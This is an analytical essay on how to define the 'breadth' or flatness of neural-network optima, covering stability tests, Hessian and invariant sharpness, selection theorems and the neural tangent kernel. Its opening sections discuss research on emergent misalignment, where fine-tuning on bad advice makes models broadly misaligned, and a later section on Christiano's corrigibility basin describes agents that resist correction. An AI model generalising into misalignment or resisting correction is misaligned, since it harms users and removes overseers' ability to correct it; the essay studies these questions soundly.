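The stability test uses Wentworth's October definition of breadth, which is tolerance of small changes to the parameters. It measures this tolerance relative to the size of the parameters, and only for the vector or adapter that fine-tuning added. Rescaling A and B in opposite directions doesn't affect the measurement, so the test avoids one of the problems with curvature. It doesn't measure the size of a basin or the volume of a set of solutions.

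Relative noise creates a different difficulty because, if y is as long as x, a larger solution receives more noise at the same ε. If two solutions have the same curvature but one is twice as large, the larger one's loss rises four times as much. The narrow solutions tended to need larger parameters, so part of their instability may be another result of their inefficiency.

The general solution also had a lower training loss, which alone could explain why training favors it. The return to general misalignment after the penalty was removed fits this explanation. Suppose the loss is (w − 3)² and we add a penalty of 2w². Training ends at w = 1, and when we remove the penalty it moves to w = 3, however wide or narrow the valley is. The narrow solution was likewise an optimum of the loss plus a penalty, and may never have been an optimum of the loss itself.

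It is less obvious why general misalignment should fit medical examples better. In the discussion of the post, one of its authors suggested that a narrow model needs an internal test for whether a question is medical, and that rare failures of this test add a lot to the loss. Suppose a general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.5, while a narrow model gives it 0.6 in 95 per cent of cases and 0.001 in the rest. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, so the narrow model has a higher average loss (0.83 against 0.69) even though its average probability is also higher (0.57 against 0.5).

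A commenter doubted this because language models are very good at recognising medical questions. The author had not yet tested the idea. Another commenter thought that changing a model's general character takes less data than teaching it an arbitrary condition for when to behave differently. If so, the difference would come from what earlier training had made easy to represent, which could explain the low loss and the small parameters without any preference for flat optima.

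Later work supports the idea that the general solution is hard to avoid. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and varied how the step size changed during training. They found no run that was clearly better aligned than another at an equal or lower training loss. Such a run could have indicated a separate, narrower solution. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. Either all the runs reached the same minimum or they reached different minima that produce the same problem.

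In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) questioned how robust emergent misalignment is. They alternated risky and safe financial advice in training and reproduced the effect. Forty safe examples seemed enough to reverse it, and more risky advice didn't bring it back, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. This result doesn't contradict the stability measurements, but it suggests that a comparison on one dataset may reflect superficial features of that dataset.

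How far misalignment spreads also varies with the training data. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent, respectively, of test prompts outside their training subjects. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that, in synthetic tasks, misalignment spread further from those the original model had learned well. It suggests that such tasks may rely on computations shared across subjects. These results describe only behaviour, so they don't show whether misalignment that spreads further comes from flatter solutions.

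### The "broad basin" of corrigibility

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has used similar language to make a more hopeful claim about corrigible AI systems, which are systems that help people to correct them. He argued that a sufficiently corrigible agent will tend to become more corrigible over time, and called corrigibility a "broad basin of attraction" towards acceptable outcomes.

The points in the basin of corrigibility are an agent's dispositions, and the agent's own conduct and people's corrections move it between them. Suppose a score from 0 to 1 measures how corrigible an agent is. Above 0.3, each round of correction moves the agent halfway to 1; below 0.3, the agent resists correction and moves halfway to 0. The basin then runs from 0.3 to 1. This example has a basin of attraction but no loss function, so it makes no sense to ask how flat the optimum is.

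Results about flat minima neither support nor undermine Christiano's claim about the basin of corrigibility. Rescaling a network's weights can change the curvature of the loss without changing the function the network computes. Two networks can therefore have the same dispositions, and so the same place in the basin, while one is at a flat minimum and the other at a sharp one. Testing the claim would require studying how agents respond to correction, and whether slightly uncooperative agents become more or less cooperative.

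## What would a rigorous definition have to specify?

Christiano's basin consists of an agent's dispositions, while Wentworth's basins consist of parameter settings. "The solution survives small changes" could therefore refer to changes in dispositions, parameters, or the environment. A rigorous definition of breadth or robustness has to specify which kind of change it means and settle several other questions, all of which, like this one, caused trouble in an earlier example.

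1. What changes: the parameters, the function or the environment? In the photograph example, the solutions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally broad, but only (1, 0) survives a change of background.
2. How large are the changes, and how likely is each one? A language model can tolerate large random changes to its weights and still fail after a much smaller move in its sharpest direction.
3. Should the measure stay the same when we describe the same function differently? Rescaling can raise the largest curvature from 4 to 200 without affecting any prediction.
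4. What happens where the curvature is zero? The determinant formula for volume then divides by zero, as it would for nearly every large network.
5. Which search process does the definition refer to, and from which starting points? In the two-valley example, larger steps moved the starting point 8.1 from one basin to the other.
6. Which environments count as near? A limit on KL divergence from the training distribution excludes every case that never occurs in training.
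7. Can anyone estimate the measure for a large network? The local volumes of large networks come out too low by millions of orders of magnitude.

### Scale, units and comparisons

The size of the parameter change can reverse which of two optima ranks as broader. For example, the losses w² and 100w⁴ both have their minimum at w = 0. At a distance of 0.01, the first loss is 0.0001 and the second is 0.000001. At a distance of 0.5, they are 0.25 and 6.25. The second optimum is broader for changes smaller than 0.1 and narrower for larger ones.

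Some measures, such as the largest rise in loss within a fixed distance, are defined at an explicit scale. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes that this measure depends on the largest curvature when the distance is small. At larger distances, it can rank solutions differently. The right scale depends on the application, since mutations, SGD noise and weight rounding produce changes of different sizes.

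A definition also needs units. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that a metric G, which assigns lengths to parameter changes, also defines a unit of volume, proportional to √det G. They calculated a standard score for comparing Bayesian models, which includes the determinant of the Hessian, without accounting for the metric. The score for a small network changed from −212.7 to −227.1 when they rewrote the network with weight normalisation, even though it fitted the data exactly as well as before.

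A definition meant to predict where training ends can take its metric from the optimiser. Adam, for example, adjusts the step size for each parameter, which amounts to measuring distance differently from plain gradient descent. Kristiadi and colleagues took this into account and found that Adam reached much sharper minima than SGD.

The Fisher information matrix is a popular metric for predicting generalisation. It measures a parameter change by its effect on the model's predicted probabilities. Like other metrics based on outputs, it has no inverse in networks with more parameters than they need. Engineers usually add a small constant to make it invertible, after which it no longer measures only changes in the predictions.

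Even a measure with well-chosen units may not be comparable between models. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) argues that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned, and so has no consistent meaning across architectures or tasks. In its experiments, SAM and related methods often improved results while sharpness increased. A definition should therefore also state which systems it can be used to compare.

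### How the candidates compare

| Candidate | What changes | Size and likelihood of changes | Same after relabelling? | Zero curvature | Search process | Environments | Large networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian sharpness | Parameters | Ordinary distance, very small changes | No | Determinant fails; trace and largest eigenvalue still work | None specified | Training data | Trace and largest eigenvalue can be estimated |
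| Invariant sharpness | Parameters | Distance under a chosen metric, very small changes | Yes, if the metric is converted too | Fisher metric may have no inverse | None, unless the optimiser supplies the metric | Training data | Approximations lose exact invariance |
| Solution-set dimension | Parameters | None; the loss must stay at its minimum | Yes | Counts free directions | None specified | Training data | Needs a cut-off for "zero" |
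| Volume under a prior | Parameters | Prior and a fixed tolerance | Yes, if the prior is converted too | Included | Random sampling | Training data | In effect, lower bounds of unknown accuracy |
| Learning coefficient | Parameters | Tolerance tends to zero | Yes | Distinguishes degrees of flatness | Bayesian learning | One distribution | May rank checkpoints; absolute values doubtful |
| Mutational robustness | Genotype | Single mutations and a fitness tolerance | Yes, if the mutations stay the same | Counts neutral mutations | Mutation and selection in a large population | Fixed | Random weight changes are a rough counterpart |
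| Regret under environment change | Environment | Worst case in a chosen family | Yes | Irrelevant, since only behaviour counts | None specified | Must be listed | Requires the best achievable result in each environment |

Mutational robustness has the most complete specification because biology supplies much of it. The mutations that define a small change are also the steps that evolution takes. In a neural network, the training steps depend on the gradient of the loss, the data and the optimiser, so robustness to random weight changes may be weak evidence of robustness to the changes that training makes.

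Regret is the only candidate that deals with new environments, but it leaves out how a system came to perform well in them. No candidate fills every column in a way that suits trained networks, and a candidate may not need to, since a theorem about a search process can use a measure defined without reference to one.

### A definition needs two theorems

To support a conclusion about trained systems, an argument from breadth needs two theorems as well as a definition that answers all seven questions. The first, a search theorem, shows that a particular process reaches optima with the defined property. The second, a consequence theorem, shows that systems at those optima are modular, pursue goals or generalise well.

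Miyagawa has both for generalisation. His search theorem is the bound from the section on curvature, which limits the trace T of the quotient Hessian when SGD is stable. His consequence theorem limits the mean squared error on new cases to

2νε²(C·T + L²) + 4M²δ.

- ε is the radius of the neighbourhoods around the training examples, and ν measures how unevenly new cases are spread among them.
- δ is the share of new cases outside all of these neighbourhoods.
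- C depends on the network's first layer and on the size of the inputs.
- L limits how fast the correct answer changes with the input.
- M limits the size of the correct answers and of the network's outputs.

Miyagawa tested the consequence theorem on small networks, and all 28 that fitted their training data satisfied the bound. He drew the new cases from neighbourhoods of radius 0.15 around the training examples, so δ was zero by design. This condition is much harder to meet when the data are spread over many dimensions. Covering a ten-dimensional cube of side 1 with neighbourhoods of radius 0.1 takes at least 3.9 billion examples.

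The two theorems fit together formally, but the combined bound can be too loose to rule anything out. In Miyagawa's test, C was typically about 6 and M about 0.49, so the mean squared error could not exceed 0.96. At his step size of 0.1, the search theorem limits T to 20 even with single-example batches, which give the tightest limit. With T = 20, the consequence theorem allows an error of at least 5.4, more than five times the maximum. The test succeeded because it used measured values of T instead of the search theorem's limit.

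Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima*, give two more results based on the trace of G⁻¹H, where G is the Fisher matrix. They argue that SGD concentrates on minima where this trace is small, and they connect the trace to generalisation through a PAC-Bayes bound. Taken literally, the assumptions of their theorem about where SGD concentrates conflict. The theorem assumes that the training loss is zero at every minimum, that SGD's noise there is proportional to G, and that G has only positive eigenvalues. But SGD has no noise at zero loss, so G would have to be zero. They acknowledge that the loss did not reach zero in some of their experiments, and that their practical estimate of the trace is only approximately invariant.

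*A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) may provide a theorem connecting flatness to compression. It proves bounds that involve sharpness and shows that some invariant versions of sharpness tighten them. In its experiments, however, relative flatness, another invariant measure, showed no significant correlation.

The two theorems must also use the same measure for exceptions. Suppose 99 per cent of training runs end in broad optima, and 99 per cent of broad optima, by volume, are modular. Training might still never produce a modular system, because the runs that reach broad optima could all end in the other 1 per cent. The consequence theorem therefore has to cover every broad optimum, or at least those the search process tends to reach.

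### How selection theorems can fail to apply

Adam Shimi divides each of Wentworth's selection theorems into three parts: a selection pressure, a class of environments, and a constraint on the resulting agents. The pressure can be a mechanism, such as natural selection, or a criterion, such as the requirement that no other strategy dominates the agent's. A mechanism always implies some criterion, but we can't infer from a criterion alone what process, if any, enforces it.

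According to Shimi, existing selection theorems mostly use criteria, and people tend to prove them backwards, starting with the kind of agent they want to describe and looking for a criterion that only such agents meet. This shows which criterion would select those agents, not which agents a real process selects. It also risks building the conclusion into the criterion. The theorems by Richens and colleagues on world models use low regret as their criterion, so they provide a consequence theorem without a search theorem.

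Theorems about internal structure are harder. A search might always find some improvised design that performs well without that structure, so Shimi expects these theorems to give only probabilistic guarantees. He lists several ways to argue for them and ways to attack each argument.

| Argument for the structure | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Agents with the structure are easier to find | The process also easily finds many agents without it |
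| Most of the agents that meet the criterion have it | A count shows that they are not a majority |
| Random sampling usually produces agents with it | The real process samples differently |

The binary perceptron is an example of the last failure, since reliable, stable algorithms there avoid the isolated solutions that random sampling would find.

A definition must specify the class of environments. More varied environments make a theorem easier to prove, because they expose more weaknesses in agents that lack the structure, but harder to apply, because the real system must have faced the same variety. Richens and Everitt's theorem, for example, requires low regret under every local intervention, which is far more than most training provides. Shimi therefore recommends the smallest class that still makes the proof work.

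Anyone who applies a selection theorem also has to check that the real process works as the theorem assumes. The theorem on mutational robustness needs a large population, so it doesn't apply to SGD on a single network. Finally, they have to work out what the theorem's terms refer to in the real system, such as what counts as a module in a transformer. Shimi thinks most applications of theorems go wrong at this step, and he had no general method for it.

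### Can one measure serve both theorems?

A single definition may be impossible if the two theorems require it to have incompatible properties. In the (ab − 1)² example, a measure for search has to give (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) different values, while a measure for generalisation has to give them the same value. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) points out that rescaling changes the slope of the loss as well as its curvature. If sensitivity to rescaling were a reason to reject curvature altogether, it would be an equally good reason to reject gradient-based training.

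The demands conflict only if the measure has to predict both outcomes exactly, but implications in one direction can be enough for an argument. Suppose we train the model abx on a single example with x = 1. At an exact solution, the largest curvature is 2(a² + b²), which is at least 4|ab|. Gradient descent with learning rate η can't settle where the curvature exceeds 2/η, so it can't settle on a function with |ab| above 1/(2η). With η = 0.1, the model can only learn to multiply its input by a number between −5 and 5.

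The curvature depends on how we parameterise the model, but this limit concerns only the function. Gradient descent also avoids some parameter settings, such as (10, 0.1), that produce permitted functions, but this doesn't change which functions are permitted. The argument still needs a theorem showing that functions within the limit generalise well.

Such implications may hold for one kind of model but not another. *Flatness is a False Friend* argues that weight decay, which engineers often use to improve generalisation, should increase Hessian-based sharpness. In the (ab − 1)² example, weight decay reduces sharpness, because the solutions with the smallest weights are also the flattest.

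### Is breadth the wrong quantity?

*Why I stopped being into basin broadness* argues that how a network's outputs respond to its weights is more relevant to generalisation than the Hessian. The Hessian combines this response with derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Those derivatives mostly measure how far the outputs are from their targets, which is a poor guide to how the network will generalise.

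The post favours the neural tangent kernel, which compares two inputs by multiplying the matching entries of their behavioural gradients g and adding the results:

K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′).

Suppose the output for x′ is too high by r, and gradient descent takes a small step to reduce the squared error on that example. The output for x then changes by about −2ηr·K(x, x′). The kernel therefore measures how learning from one example affects the prediction for another input, even one outside the training set.

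In the photograph example, the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has the behavioural gradient (x₁, x₂). The kernel between a cow on grass, (1, 1), and a cow on sand, (1, −1), is 1 − 1 = 0, so training on cows on grass never changes the prediction for a cow on sand. The Hessian of the training loss can't show this because it contains no information about cows on sand. But the kernel is the same at every solution of this model, so it doesn't show which solution is robust either.

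On the training examples, the kernel is JJᵀ, where J is Hebbar's matrix of behavioural gradients. The Hessian at an exact solution is 2JᵀJ, so it has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the kernel, apart from the factor of 2. Like the Hessian, the kernel depends on the parametrisation. For the model abx, K(1, 1) is a² + b², which is 2 at the solution (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), although both give the same function. This dependence is appropriate for predicting the next step of gradient descent, but it means the kernel is not a property of the function alone. To predict a whole training run from one kernel, we would also need the behavioural gradients to stay nearly constant.

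The post acknowledges that the kernel can miss important parts of a network. For example, an attention layer can saturate so that almost no gradient passes through it, and the network's activations may then be a better guide. A commenter replied that singular learning theory already answers the question about breadth, because the learning coefficient still distinguishes optima where second derivatives vanish, though the theory's theorems are about Bayesian learners.
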